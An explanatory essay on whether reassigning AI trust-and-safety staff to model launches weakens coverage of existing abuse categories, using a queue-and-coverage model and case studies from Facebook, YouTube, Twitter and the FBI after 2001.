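# What happens to existing abuse work when AI safety staff are moved to a new model launch

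## What safety staff do, and what a model launch asks of them

Trust and safety is the part of a technology company that writes rules against misuse, detects breaches and acts on them. At an AI company, misuse includes fraud, spam, child sexual abuse material, covert political influence campaigns and requests for help with weapons. Each of these is a harm category, a kind of abuse with its own policy and often its own specialists. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both employ teams for this work and now release several major models a year.

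Every major release needs testing, new detection tools and a long safety document, and many of the people who can do that work deal with fraud or child abuse the rest of the year. If they spend six weeks on the new model, the older kinds of abuse may get less attention. Displacement occurs when moving staff or attention to one task lowers protection in another category. This can plainly happen, but outsiders know much less about how often it happens at AI companies or how much harm it causes, because the companies publish very little about who works on what. Much of what outsiders do know comes from job advertisements, which describe the work a company wants done and are only indirect evidence of the work its staff do.

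### From a written rule to a closed account

The work starts with a written policy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a Safeguards team that designs the company's Usage Policy and tests it with outside specialists in areas such as terrorism, child safety and mental health. The specialists identify areas of concern, the team gives the model difficult prompts, and the results shape the policy, the training and the detection tools.

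A policy has to be clear enough for both human reviewers and classifiers, which are automated detectors that flag or block inputs, outputs or accounts. Policy, classifier and investigation work overlap in practice. For example, Anthropic advertised for a fraud and scams specialist who would draft the policy and the guidelines that power the classifiers, and share in the investigators' work.

Anthropic then runs several classifiers at once, each built to detect a particular harm while the conversation goes on. It also compares hashes (digital fingerprints) of uploaded images with databases of known child abuse images. OpenAI runs a similar filter on uploads. According to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI also uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, to find abusive images that nobody has catalogued yet. If a user seems to be producing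 spam or malware, Anthropic's system can automatically give the model extra instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it from answering.

When the software cannot settle a case, human reviewers read the flagged material and decide whether it breaks the policy. Another job advertisement, OpenAI's *Operations Enablement Program Manager, User Safety & Risk Operations*, shows that the company divides this work between its own employees and outsourcing firms. A separate group takes the urgent cases. In this group, OpenAI's *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* handles escalations from every harm area and works rotating shifts, including nights and holidays.

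Investigation is slower work. A single message from an influence campaign may look harmless, so Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for patterns across an account. Its threat intelligence staff look for unusual spikes in activity, check them against outside data and monitor hacker forums. Their findings feed back into the detectors.

The last step is action on the account, from a warning to termination. Some of these decisions will be wrong, and users appeal. OpenAI's *User Safety and Risk Operations Analyst* lists handling appeals among the role's duties, alongside moderating content and labelling examples. Some cases also go to the authorities. OpenAI reports confirmed child sexual abuse material to bodies such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports.

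### What a launch adds

The best-known addition is red-teaming, in which a company pays or assigns people to try to make the model misbehave. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had access to versions of the model for several months. Company staff still have to brief outside red-teamers, read their findings and get the problems fixed. The list of things to check also grows with each model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes regression testing of the Astra model against known jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), in addition to new internal and external red-teaming.

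A launch also involves standing tests in the older abuse categories. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, and one that Anthropic published in June 2026 has sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, election integrity and influence campaigns. Models grade most of the answers in tests like these, and people check the grading for accuracy. Someone who knows the subject still has to decide what a bad answer looks like and what to do about it. Deciding what to do can take substantial work. In the card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called the results mixed compared with the previous version and said undesirable responses to single harmful requests were somewhat more common than in recent models.

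The cards are very long. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, says the card for those two models is 319 pages, and the reviewer admitted skipping parts of it.

New products also raise policy questions that existing rules don't answer, so Anthropic has a *Product Policy Manager, Product Risk* to assess launches for safety risks and arrange the fixes. Staff also have to fit the classifiers to the new model. The fullest description of this work is for Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards*, who configures and tests classifiers on every platform, plans how much computing power they will need, prepares a way to roll back, coordinates a "war room" on launch day and drives the go/no-go decisions. Real-time cover may run into the early morning or late evening. After release, the classifiers need tuning as customers complain about harmless requests that have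 been blocked.

This work recurs. In a July 2026 job advertisement, Anthropic referred to "an accelerating model launch cadence". The job was to manage the evaluations, reports and board approvals required by its frontier safety framework, the company's published rules on severe risks.

But some launch work also addresses older harms, including spam, one of the oldest forms of online abuse. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, staff found that it could help people generate and distribute spam. Before release, they built new spam detection and an option to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

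### Who can stand in for whom

A fair number of safety staff can do both existing abuse work and launch work, so a company can move them between the two. OpenAI's *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* is a post for a "scrappy generalist" whose portfolio "will change with company priorities" and may span established harm areas or new product launches. An older advertisement, OpenAI's *Trust & Safety Analyst*, puts launch preparation, urgent cases, labelling, moderation and appeals in the same job. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* similarly combines enforcing the rules with testing models. Anthropic's threat intelligence team investigates real misuse and also looks for new ways around the company's own safeguards, according to *Jacob Klein*, RSA Conference's speaker profile of the team's head.

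Data analysis, investigation, policy drafting, queue management and classifier engineering all move fairly easily between everyday abuse work and a launch, but specialist knowledge of a harm does not. A good fraud analyst, for example, could not immediately take over child safety work. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) involves regular exposure to explicit material about children, managing outside reviewers who also see it, and making reports to NCMEC. Preferred candidates know the scales for classifying abuse images and the hash-matching tools that find copies.

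A child safety specialist can write test prompts for a new model without much preparation, whereas a launch generalist cannot cover the child safety queue in return. Outsourced reviewers ease the resulting shortage a little, since they probably stay on their queues during a launch while employees are pulled away. But employees train those reviewers, check their decisions and rule on ambiguous cases, so the reviewers may keep working through the queue while the quality of their decisions gradually declines.

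Companies plan for the end of a launch. At Anthropic, the launch manager hands monitoring over to "sustaining engineering teams" once things settle and then moves to the next release. OpenAI's *Device Safety & Risk Operations Specialist, User Safety & Risk Operations* describes a similar arrangement for consumer hardware, in which one person sets up the workflows, runs them through the early period and hands them over. Each handover frees the launch staff but adds to the permanent teams' work and, unless those teams grow, leaves them a little less time for their existing work.

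### Coverage, and what a backlog does to it

Coverage is the share of the abuse in a category that a company detects, reviews and acts on in time to matter. It is the product of three shares:

$$C = d \times r \times t$$

Here $d$ is the share of abuse that the company detects, $r$ is the share of detected cases that it reviews, and $t$ is the share of reviewed cases in which it acts soon enough. (A decision by a classifier alone counts as a review.) If a company detects 80% of scams, reviews 90% of those and acts in time on 75% of the ones it reviews, coverage is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 54%. If timely action falls to 50% and the other shares stay the same, coverage falls to 36%. Cutting any one share by a third cuts coverage by a third. A company that detects only half of the scams cannot get coverage above 50%, however good its reviewers are.

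A company has to estimate $d$, for instance by checking a random sample of traffic, because it can't count undetected abuse. It can calculate the other two shares from its own records.

An invented example shows how lending staff affects $t$. Fifty reviewers can clear 1,000 cases a day, and 900 arrive. The company lends ten reviewers to a launch for six weeks. Capacity falls to 800, so the backlog of flagged cases awaiting review grows by 100 a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, calculates the new backlog as the old one plus arriving work minus capacity, with a minimum of zero. It also cites Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, which gives the expected wait as the backlog divided by the rate at which work leaves the queue. After 42 days the backlog is 4,200 cases, and at 800 a day a new case waits a little over five days.

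When the ten come back, capacity returns to 1,000 cases a day, but 900 new cases still arrive every day. That leaves only 100 a day for the backlog, which takes another 42 days to clear.

| Day | Reviewers on the queue | Backlog | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | none |
| 16 | 40 | 1,600 | 2 days |
| 42 | 40, then 50 | 4,200 | about 5 days |
| 64 | 50 | 2,000 | 2 days |
| 84 | 50 | 0 | none |

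In this example, the detectors work as well as before and reviewers eventually get to every case, so the only change is that reviews come later. Suppose a scam account does its damage within two days. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, every case arriving between day 16 and day 64 gets reviewed too late to prevent the damage, and coverage from human review is zero for those 48 days. A report giving only the number of cases reviewed over the 84 days would not show this gap.

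The result depends heavily on spare capacity. Lending five reviewers would have cut capacity to 900 a day, exactly matching arrivals. If arrivals were steady, this would create no backlog, so the entire backlog comes from lending the other five. In practice, arrivals are uneven, and a queue with no spare capacity will grow on busy days. A launch may also bring new users and more flagged traffic. If arrivals rise to 1,000 a day and stay there, the backlog reaches 8,400 by day 42 and never clears, because even the full team can only keep pace with new arrivals.

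Real teams do not take cases strictly in order. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) models a platform where an AI system predicts what kind of violation each post contains and sorts it into a separate queue, and notes that delays in removing content such as hate speech can worsen the harm. Sorting protects the highest-priority categories by shifting nearly all of the delay to the lowest, which an average wait across the whole operation would hide.

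Detection can also suffer, though the effect appears later. Classifiers are trained on reviewers' decisions, and *QUEST* (2021), a paper on Facebook's review system, describes dividing reviewers' time between labelling examples and enforcing the rules as one of the main planning problems. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) models this link mathematically, with congestion among human reviewers delaying what the algorithm learns from them. A company that stops labelling during a launch to keep up with its review queue may therefore see no backlog, but find months later that its classifiers miss the newest scams.

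### Reassignment and other reasons for a gap

Reassignment for a launch is meant to be temporary. The staff stay at the company and can return to their previous work. Several other situations look similar from outside but call for different remedies.

Layoffs remove capacity permanently, so in the example above the ten reviewers never return and the backlog grows until the company hires, automates or stops reviewing some cases. When staff quit, the company loses capacity without choosing to, and it can also lose knowledge that isn't in any manual. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported on safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who quit publicly within about a week of each other in February.

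A reorganisation may keep the same number of staff but change whom they report to and what they can see. Google's decision to move a 90-person AI responsibility team from its DeepMind laboratory to global affairs is an example. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* (Blueprint for Free Speech) reports worries about the team's access, independence and ability to detect threats, rather than about whether its staff are still doing their jobs. A reorganisation can also include departures. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) describes a reported departure in July 2026, as part of a reorganisation that put research and safety under one executive. Sometimes even the basic facts are disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's reply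 that the team remains.

Finally, enforcement may fall because a company has decided to allow more. In August 2026 Anthropic retuned the biology classifiers on its Fable 5 model because they were catching too many harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anyone counting interventions would see a sharp drop that month that had nothing to do with staffing. Enforcement would also fall if a company loosened a policy because it thought the harm was minor or the rule too strict. That choice may be a bad one, but returning staff to their previous work would not reverse it.

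A claim that a launch opened a gap therefore has to answer three questions.

- **Who moved?** A good answer gives a team or a number of people, with dates and the task they went to.
- **Which category lost coverage?** This takes a figure from before and after, such as waiting time or the share of cases closed within a deadline, for one harm category.
- **What shows that the move caused the loss?** This is the hardest to answer, because a launch changes so much else at the same moment.

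In the invented example, if all fifty reviewers had stayed and arrivals had risen to 1,100 a day, the backlog would have grown by the same 100 cases a day. The size of the backlog alone therefore can't show whether moving staff or a rise in cases caused the growth. Distinguishing the two requires arrival figures, a comparison with a category that kept its staff, or a recovery that starts when people return.

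Public evidence rarely shows how a launch affects existing abuse work. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the level of care he thought necessary. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. Robinson's account of the pace deserves weight because he was there. But his complaint is about the handling of dangerous capabilities, and in the quoted remarks he doesn't name any group of staff who left abuse work or any category of abuse work that suffered as a result.

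## Facebook and YouTube in 2020: what happened when human reviewers were sent home

Social media companies publish far more about their enforcement than AI companies do. In March 2020, Facebook and YouTube sent human reviewers home because of the coronavirus and lost much of their review capacity within days. This works as a natural experiment because an outside event reduced the number of reviewers for reasons unrelated to how much abuse the companies were catching.

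Lockdowns also changed what users did, which makes the effect of sending reviewers home harder to isolate. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told reporters on 18 March that use of the company's services was surging and that isolation might lead to more depression, according to Facebook's (2020) transcript. Both changes would tend to add harmful posts, so if a company removed fewer posts that spring, it is unlikely to be because users posted fewer harmful ones.

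### Facebook's order of priority

Contractors at outside firms did much of Facebook's reviewing, and the company did not want them reviewing suicide or child abuse material at home. It could not ensure they took breaks and got counselling there, and reviewing some queues at home raised questions about users' privacy. Facebook therefore moved review of suicide and self-injury, child exploitation and terrorism to full-time employees, and Zuckerberg said it was "surging" the number of people on them. He acknowledged that this would take effort away from categories with less immediate physical danger.

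By May the company had cut other work. Zuckerberg and Guy Rosen, the vice president of integrity, described the cuts on another press call (transcribed in Facebook, 2020). Reviewers put first reviews of severe reports ahead of appeals. Staff stopped sampling and labelling content for measurement. Users who reported a post saw a notice that the company could not review every report. Rosen added that most reviewers could work from home by then, so capacity was already recovering halfway through the second quarter.

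That quarter, April to June, was the first full one after the closure. The table uses the counts from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), which include every piece of content the company acted on, whether by removing it, putting a warning over it or disabling the account.

| Category | Service | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury | Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
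| Suicide and self-injury | Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation | Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation | Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,400 | −52% |
| Hate speech | Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |
| Hate speech | Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | +308% |
| Bullying and harassment | Facebook | 2.3 million | 2.4 million | +4% |
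| Violent and graphic content | Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | −41% |

The steepest fall was in suicide and self-injury, which Facebook had made a top priority and given extra employees. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, attributed this to the company's heavy reliance on people in this category and in child exploitation. They review the posts, and their decisions also improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical posts, so one missing human decision can lead to many fewer automated removals.

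Setting priorities also did not solve the shortage of reviewers, because Facebook would not let contractors view most of its highest-priority material at home, and the extra employees evidently did not make up for them. Rosen maintained that staff still acted on the most harmful content within these categories. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company can check it, because the published figures count a livestreamed suicide attempt the same as a mild post.

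In contrast, hate speech removals rose because of automation. In the first quarter, Facebook extended its detection software in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved it in English. In the second, it made further improvements in English, Spanish and Burmese. Some of the increase would therefore have happened even if reviewers had not been sent home. Outsiders also cannot tell how accurate the extra removals were, because Facebook had stopped offering many of the appeals that would have exposed mistakes.

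### Did the categories that need human judgement fall furthest?

In March, Zuckerberg had suggested predicting which categories would suffer by looking at their proactive rate, Facebook's term for the share of content its systems found before a user reported it. The rate turned out to be a poor guide. On Instagram, it was almost 90% for suicide and self-injury in the first quarter, but enforcement then fell by 79%. For hate speech it was 45%, yet enforcement quadrupled.

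The proactive rate measures who finds a post first, not who decides what to do about it. Rosen said on the May call that Facebook's software leaves the decision on some flagged posts to a person. When reviewers are unavailable, those posts stay up, so $d$ in the coverage formula holds steady while $r$ falls. The posts are also left out of the proactive rate, because Facebook calculates it only from content it has acted on.

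Bullying and child exploitation do not fit neatly with the simple version of the finding. Recognizing bullying depends heavily on context, and of the bullying Facebook acted on, its systems found only about 16% before users reported it. Enforcement against bullying still rose slightly, which Rosen credited to better technology and the return of some reviewers. Enforcement against child exploitation rose on Facebook but halved on Instagram, possibly because the company built some of its detection systems for Facebook first and brought them to Instagram later. Rosen did not explain the fall in violent and graphic content.

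The figures better support a narrower claim, that enforcement fell most where Facebook wanted a person to decide but could not use its usual reviewers. On Facebook itself, however, enforcement against suicide content had begun to fall earlier. Gizmodo pointed out that the company had acted on 5 million pieces in the last quarter of 2019, so most of the drop came before the offices closed or just as they did.

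The falls on Instagram are more convincing, although the table exaggerates them. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition* (Rosen, 2020) reports that new matching technology had just raised Instagram's count of actions on suicide content by 40%, and that similar improvements had raised its child exploitation count. Measured from the last quarter of 2019 instead, the falls are about 69% for suicide content and 30% for child exploitation.

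Instagram's numbers recovered in the third quarter. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reports that it acted on 1.3 million pieces of suicide content and 1.0 million of child exploitation, roughly the levels of early 2020. Review capacity was still below normal and detection had improved in the meantime, so the return of reviewers doesn't explain the whole recovery. Still, the numbers fell when reviewers left and recovered as they returned, which is about the best evidence of cause available from public figures. Facebook's moderators drew the same conclusion. In an open letter that November, covered by Michigan Public (2020), they wrote that the company's algorithms "cannot respond quickly enough to self-harm or child abuse". They were protesting against pressure to return to the office at the time, so they had reason to stress how much they were needed.

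None of these counts measures how much harmful content people saw. Facebook estimates that separately, as prevalence, by sampling what users view and checking what share breaks the rules. Because it had cut back sampling, it had no second-quarter figure for violent content or adult nudity. It found so little suicide content in its samples that it published only an upper limit, 0.05% of views, which was the same before and after the closure. Exposure could have doubled from 0.02% to 0.04% without changing the published number. Counts and prevalence can also move in opposite directions. Facebook put hate speech at 0.10–0.11% of views in the third quarter of 2020, when it acted on 22.1 million pieces. By the second quarter of 2021 it was acting on 31.5 million, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Reports Content Improvement, Concedes 'There Is No Perfect Here'*, and prevalence had halved to 0.05%.

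### YouTube chose more wrongful removals

YouTube had the same shortage and made a more explicit choice. Its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options. YouTube could limit its automated systems to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would keep decisions accurate but leave more harmful videos online. Or it could let the systems remove videos that no person had looked at, including some innocent ones. It chose the second option. For violent extremism and child safety it accepted even lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The videos removed there included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

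YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter and 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. This is an increase of 87%, though YouTube called it more than double. Appeals rose from 165,941 to 325,439, MyJoyOnline reported. YouTube restored 41,000 videos after appeals in the first quarter and 161,000 in the second, so the share of appeals that creators won rose from about a quarter to about half.

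Those 161,000 restored videos are 1.4% of all removals, but creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. They had less reason to appeal because YouTube mostly did not issue strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, when software alone had removed a video. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, YouTube would have removed more than 5 million videos by mistake. The true number is surely lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but the company's figures don't allow a much more precise estimate.

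In return, YouTube removed videos faster. Its product chief, Neal Mohan, said more than 70% of the removed videos had fewer than ten views (Taiwan FactCheck Center, 2020). Even so, by September the company was planning to bring back more human review. YouTube had also protected its appeals process by assigning extra staff to it, whereas Facebook had let appeals lapse.

Spring 2020 would look like YouTube's best quarter ever if judged only by removals. The loss of reviewers led to too little enforcement at Instagram but bad enforcement at YouTube, so checking for displacement only by looking for falling numbers would overlook the problem at YouTube.

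The engineers who built the classifiers kept working in 2020, and their improvements explain much of the rise in hate speech enforcement. A model launch needs those engineers, while outsourced reviewers mostly stay on their queues. A launch would therefore probably disrupt review less than the pandemic did, and detection more. The 2020 disruption was also far larger and more sudden than any launch, and nobody had time to plan a handover.

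### The break-up of Facebook's civic integrity team

Facebook's civic integrity team of roughly 300 people worked on elections and political misinformation. In early December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook spread them among teams in a larger group under Rosen, according to internal memos obtained for The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions*. Five weeks later, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol. Some of them had organised on Facebook under the slogan "Stop the Steal".

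Stop the Steal grew on Facebook while the civic integrity team was still intact, so the dates don't fit very well with blaming that growth on the team's breakup. The first Stop the Steal group appeared on election night, and it had more than 360,000 members by the time Facebook banned it on 5 November, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021). In the following days, almost all of the fastest-growing groups on the site belonged to the same movement. The civic integrity team had by then spent more than a year preparing for the election.

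An internal task force later reviewed what had gone wrong, and BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* revealed the review in 2021. The main problem, the task force found, was that no existing policy covered the harm. Facebook had rules against networks of fake accounts, but most of the movement's organisers were real people using their own names. The task force called this "coordinated authentic harm" and wrote that the company had little policy on it. Individual posts usually broke no rule. Moderators could remove a group only once it had enough separate violations, and by then other groups had replaced it.

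The warning signs were much clearer at the level of whole groups. Nearly 43% of Stop the Steal groups had at least five pieces of content that Facebook classed as violence or incitement, compared with 0.89% of civic groups in general. Recruitment was also concentrated, with 0.3% of inviters sending 30% of the invitations. But different teams handled hate, misinformation and dangerous organisations, and the full text that BuzzFeed News published describes the movement slipping through "the seams between policy areas". Staff could not add up a group's strikes across two related labels, and they recorded enforcement inconsistently, which made repeat offenders hard to trace.

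One finding does concern capacity. Far more reports of misinformation arrived than fact-checkers and the staff handling urgent cases could review. The task force did not blame the reorganisation for this or any other problem. It also described a success from the weeks after the break-up, when staff applied what they had learned to a successor movement called the Patriot Party and kept it from growing as large. The task force noted that this had taken a lot of manual work, and wondered what would reappear "once we turned our attention away".

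Facebook replied that the review was "not a definitive report" and came from one of many teams studying the events. The company conceded that it "didn't catch everything". Its spokesman Andy Stone said the people who attacked the Capitol and those who encouraged them were responsible for the violence. Monika Bickert, the vice president of content policy, denied that Facebook had dissolved the team. In an interview that Media Matters transcribed, she said the company had built a bigger team and made civic integrity part of it.

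Bickert's description is consistent with the memos, but it doesn't show that the work continued at the same level. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team who became a whistleblower, and other former employees argued that Facebook had also switched off its emergency election measures too soon. Stone replied that the company had kept the measures it needed in place into February. Staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack put more weight on leadership. In a draft memo published by Just Security (2023), they wrote that senior managers had warned about the movement and that executives held back for fear of angering Republican politicians. The break-up may have worsened the problem from December onwards, but a missing policy and reluctant executives, both present before the break-up, explain more of the failure.

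### A temporary team at Twitter

The same memo describes a closer parallel to a launch, in which Twitter concentrated staff on election work in autumn 2020 and moved them to broader enforcement afterwards. Between 27 October and 7 November, it put click-through warnings on 456 prominent tweets that broke its election rules. About half the views of those tweets came after the warning was added. During election week, when staffing for this work was at its highest, the share was more than 80%. The pattern was similar for a milder label that users did not have to click past. About 70% of views on election day came after Twitter had applied it, a higher share than for 27 October to 11 November as a whole.

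Unlike Facebook's counts, these figures measure timeliness directly, and they suggest that extra staff made labelling faster. They are weaker evidence about what happened when the staff left, because they compare the best days with a longer period that includes those days. Twitter also stopped using the click-through warning once the networks called the election, so that measure ends there. It kept applying the milder label, including to 102 of Trump's tweets between 8 November and 6 January. Labelling times for those weeks would show whether the work slowed after the reassignment, but the figures the committee staff quoted stop on 11 November.

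## The FBI after September 2001: a staff transfer measured crime by crime

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI, the main US federal investigative agency, moved agents from drugs, fraud and violent crime to counterterrorism. The record of this transfer is much fuller than Twitter's. Independent auditors later worked out what happened to each kind of crime.

The FBI is part of the Justice Department, whose Office of the Inspector General audited changes inside the bureau between fiscal years 2000 and 2003 in *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization* (2004). A follow-up, *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), extended the comparison to 2004 and examined whether anyone else had taken over the work.

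### Two ways of counting agents

The FBI plans its staffing by assigning a number of funded posts to each programme. Agents also record how they divide their time between types of case, and the FBI converts these records into full-time equivalents. Three agents who each spend a third of their time on a kidnapping count as one full-time agent. Comparing the funded posts with the full-time equivalents shows how far the actual transfer departed from the planned one.

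The auditors measured the agents' output by counting new cases and referrals to US Attorneys, the federal prosecutors. Prosecutors log referrals from every federal agency, so the auditors could check whether another agency's referrals rose as the FBI's fell. They also surveyed 3,514 state and local police agencies, of which 1,265 replied, and the Inspector General's staff spoke to about 330 officials. The auditors mostly left 2001 and 2002 out of their comparisons because the immediate response to the attacks had distorted the figures.

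### The planned cut and the real one

In May 2002 the FBI's director formally moved more than 500 agents to terrorism work. The figures for the whole period are larger:

| Ordinary crime | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded posts | 6,896 | 5,753 | −1,143 |
| Agents actually used | 6,664 | 4,474 | −2,190 |

The FBI planned to cut 17% of its posts for ordinary crime but ended up using a third fewer agents on it. On a like-for-like comparison, the actual cut was slightly less than twice the planned one. The Inspector General's office sometimes put the loss higher, at more than 2,400 agents, or over twice the plan. That figure subtracts the agents used in 2004 from the posts funded in 2000, and the FBI was not using all of those posts even in 2000.

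Only part of the planned cut of 1,143 posts was about terrorism. The FBI had removed 440 of them by fiscal 2001, probably mostly because the White House budget office had ordered it, before the attacks, to stop listing posts it could not afford. Managers therefore planned to transfer closer to 700 posts after the attacks, which makes the unplanned part look even larger.

The gap arose from many small decisions in field offices. Headquarters had told them to leave no terrorism lead unaddressed but had made no similar guarantee for ordinary crime. Managers kept counterterrorism squads fully staffed, so every vacancy in an office fell on the criminal squads. A criminal agent normally filled in for a counterterrorism agent who left on temporary duty, but criminal agents who left were usually not replaced. Criminal programmes also contributed agents to each office's surveillance unit, but counterterrorism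 squads often monopolised it, and criminal squads had to do their own surveillance.

Organised crime is the clearest example. The FBI allocated 700 posts to it in 2001 and 720 in 2004, but according to the time records, the number of agents working on it fell from 682 in 2000 to 446 in 2004. An FBI headquarters official told the Inspector General's auditors that field offices had taken agents from criminal squads to meet the rule on terrorism leads.

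The number of agents also doesn't reflect the loss of experience. Prosecutors and other law enforcement officials said that less experienced agents tended to work the criminal cases, and FBI field managers generally agreed. Some prosecutors thought this had lowered the quality of financial cases.

### Where other agencies filled the gap

The last column of the next table is the best test of substitution because it includes referrals from every federal agency. For drugs, the two referral columns only cover trafficking cases.

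| Category | FBI agents, 2000 | FBI agents, 2004 | FBI referrals | All federal referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1,390 | 530 | −44% | −1% |
| Organised crime | 682 | 446 | −37% | −31% |
| Bank fraud | 499 | 337 | −52% | −43% |
| Health care fraud | 418 | 377 | −34% | −23% |
| Bank robbery | 316 | 225 | −10% | about −10% |

The FBI's drug work lost the most agents, but overall trafficking referrals barely changed. This was partly intended, because the FBI considered which crimes other agencies also investigated when it chose what to cut. According to the 2004 audit, it chose drugs mainly because the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) also investigated them. The FBI's trafficking referrals fell by 905, while the DEA's rose by 811 and the federal firearms agency's rose by 361.

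The DEA tried to put extra agents where the FBI had cut most, but it did not match the losses everywhere. In Miami it added 24 agents while the FBI removed 69. Some DEA managers worried about smaller cities, where the FBI had been the main federal agency working on drugs. Referrals from a joint programme against major drug organisations fell by 34% across all agencies, although the programme had narrowed its guidelines in 2002 and officials had expected some decline.

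The FBI similarly cut the number of agents pursuing fugitives from 181 to 55, and it opened 1,808 fugitive cases in 2004, compared with 14,800 in 2000. The US Marshals, who also hunt fugitives, told the Inspector General's auditors that they were coping with larger caseloads, but many doubted they could keep it up without more staff. They also faced a legal obstacle, because once the FBI had obtained a federal warrant for a fugitive, no other federal agency could take the case until the FBI gave it up. One police department had more than 30 such warrants outstanding with the FBI and wanted it to pursue the cases or let someone else do so.

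### Where nobody did

Bank fraud had no agency like the DEA to take over cases from the FBI. The FBI referred 1,700 fewer bank fraud cases to prosecutors in 2004 than in 2000, and total federal referrals fell by 1,701. The FBI had revised its minimum-loss thresholds for financial cases in August 2002, and most of the cut was in small frauds. The number of agents working on bank frauds under $100,000 fell from 111 to 20, while the number working on larger ones fell only from 287 to 243. In Phoenix, the FBI opened 167 of the smaller cases in 2000 and two in 2004. Local police told the Inspector General's staff that they lacked the people and expertise to investigate these frauds alone, and as a result many went uninvestigated.

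The FBI also cut the number of agents on telemarketing fraud from 60 to 16. These schemes often cross state and national borders, so local police have trouble pursuing them even if they have the staff. In health care fraud, investigators at the federal health department raised their referrals from 60 to 137, which made up for a third of the FBI's decline.

Two of the FBI's older crime categories gained agents during the transfer, while most of the others lost them. Corporate fraud, the FBI's highest priority in financial crime, grew from 159 agents to 258 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Child sexual exploitation, which the FBI handled under its cyber crime programme, grew from 110 agents to 242, though officials in several offices told the auditors that they still had far more cases than they could investigate. Health care fraud lost agents even though it was the second-highest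 priority in financial crime.

### More bank robbery cases, less investigation

CBS News reported that the 2004 audit showed 26% fewer FBI agents working on bank robberies but 485 more cases. By the following year's audit, the increase since 2000 had reached 1,067 cases.

The number of files rose because agents were opening one for every robbery so that they could enter it in a database. If the robber had merely passed a note to the cashier, many offices closed the file immediately without investigating. The number of documents that agents added to bank robbery files, a better guide to work done, fell by 19%. As with YouTube's removals in 2020, the most obvious count rose while the work itself got worse.

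The terrorism transfer doesn't explain all of this decline, because the FBI had decided in March 2001 to concentrate on violent, costly or serial robberies. It did not always investigate robberies that met these criteria. In Ventura County, California, robbers with automatic weapons took over grocery stores and robbed the banks inside five of them. County officials told the Inspector General's staff that the FBI took no part in the investigation, even though the robberies met at least two of the criteria. FBI officials in Los Angeles said they had been unaware of the situation.

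### How much harm the cuts did

The survey suggests a milder effect than the referral figures do. In each broad area of crime, such as drugs or white-collar crime, at most 9% of responding police agencies said the FBI's shift had impaired their work. For bank robbery alone, the figure was about 10%. Officials described more serious problems in interviews, but the Inspector General's auditors had chosen many of their departments because those departments had reported an effect, good or bad.

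For bank fraud, the referral figures are probably better evidence than police forces' accounts of how their operations were affected. A force that never investigated bank fraud may truthfully report no effect when the FBI stops, even though victims now have nobody to investigate their cases. In the seven field offices the auditors visited, new bank fraud cases of $100,000 or more also fell, from 420 to 219, which suggests that the fall in referrals did not simply mean agents were bringing fewer but larger cases.

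None of this measures how much crime occurred or how many victims lost money. For the coverage formula, the auditors knew how many cases the FBI took up but not how much fraud there was to find. GAO's *FBI Transformation*, an August 2004 report by Congress's auditors, called the data inconclusive on whether the shift had hurt federal enforcement against drugs, white-collar crime and violent crime. The later audit makes a strong case that investigation of small bank frauds collapsed, but it can't show how many more frauds people committed as a result.

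### The FBI's answer, and the case for the transfer

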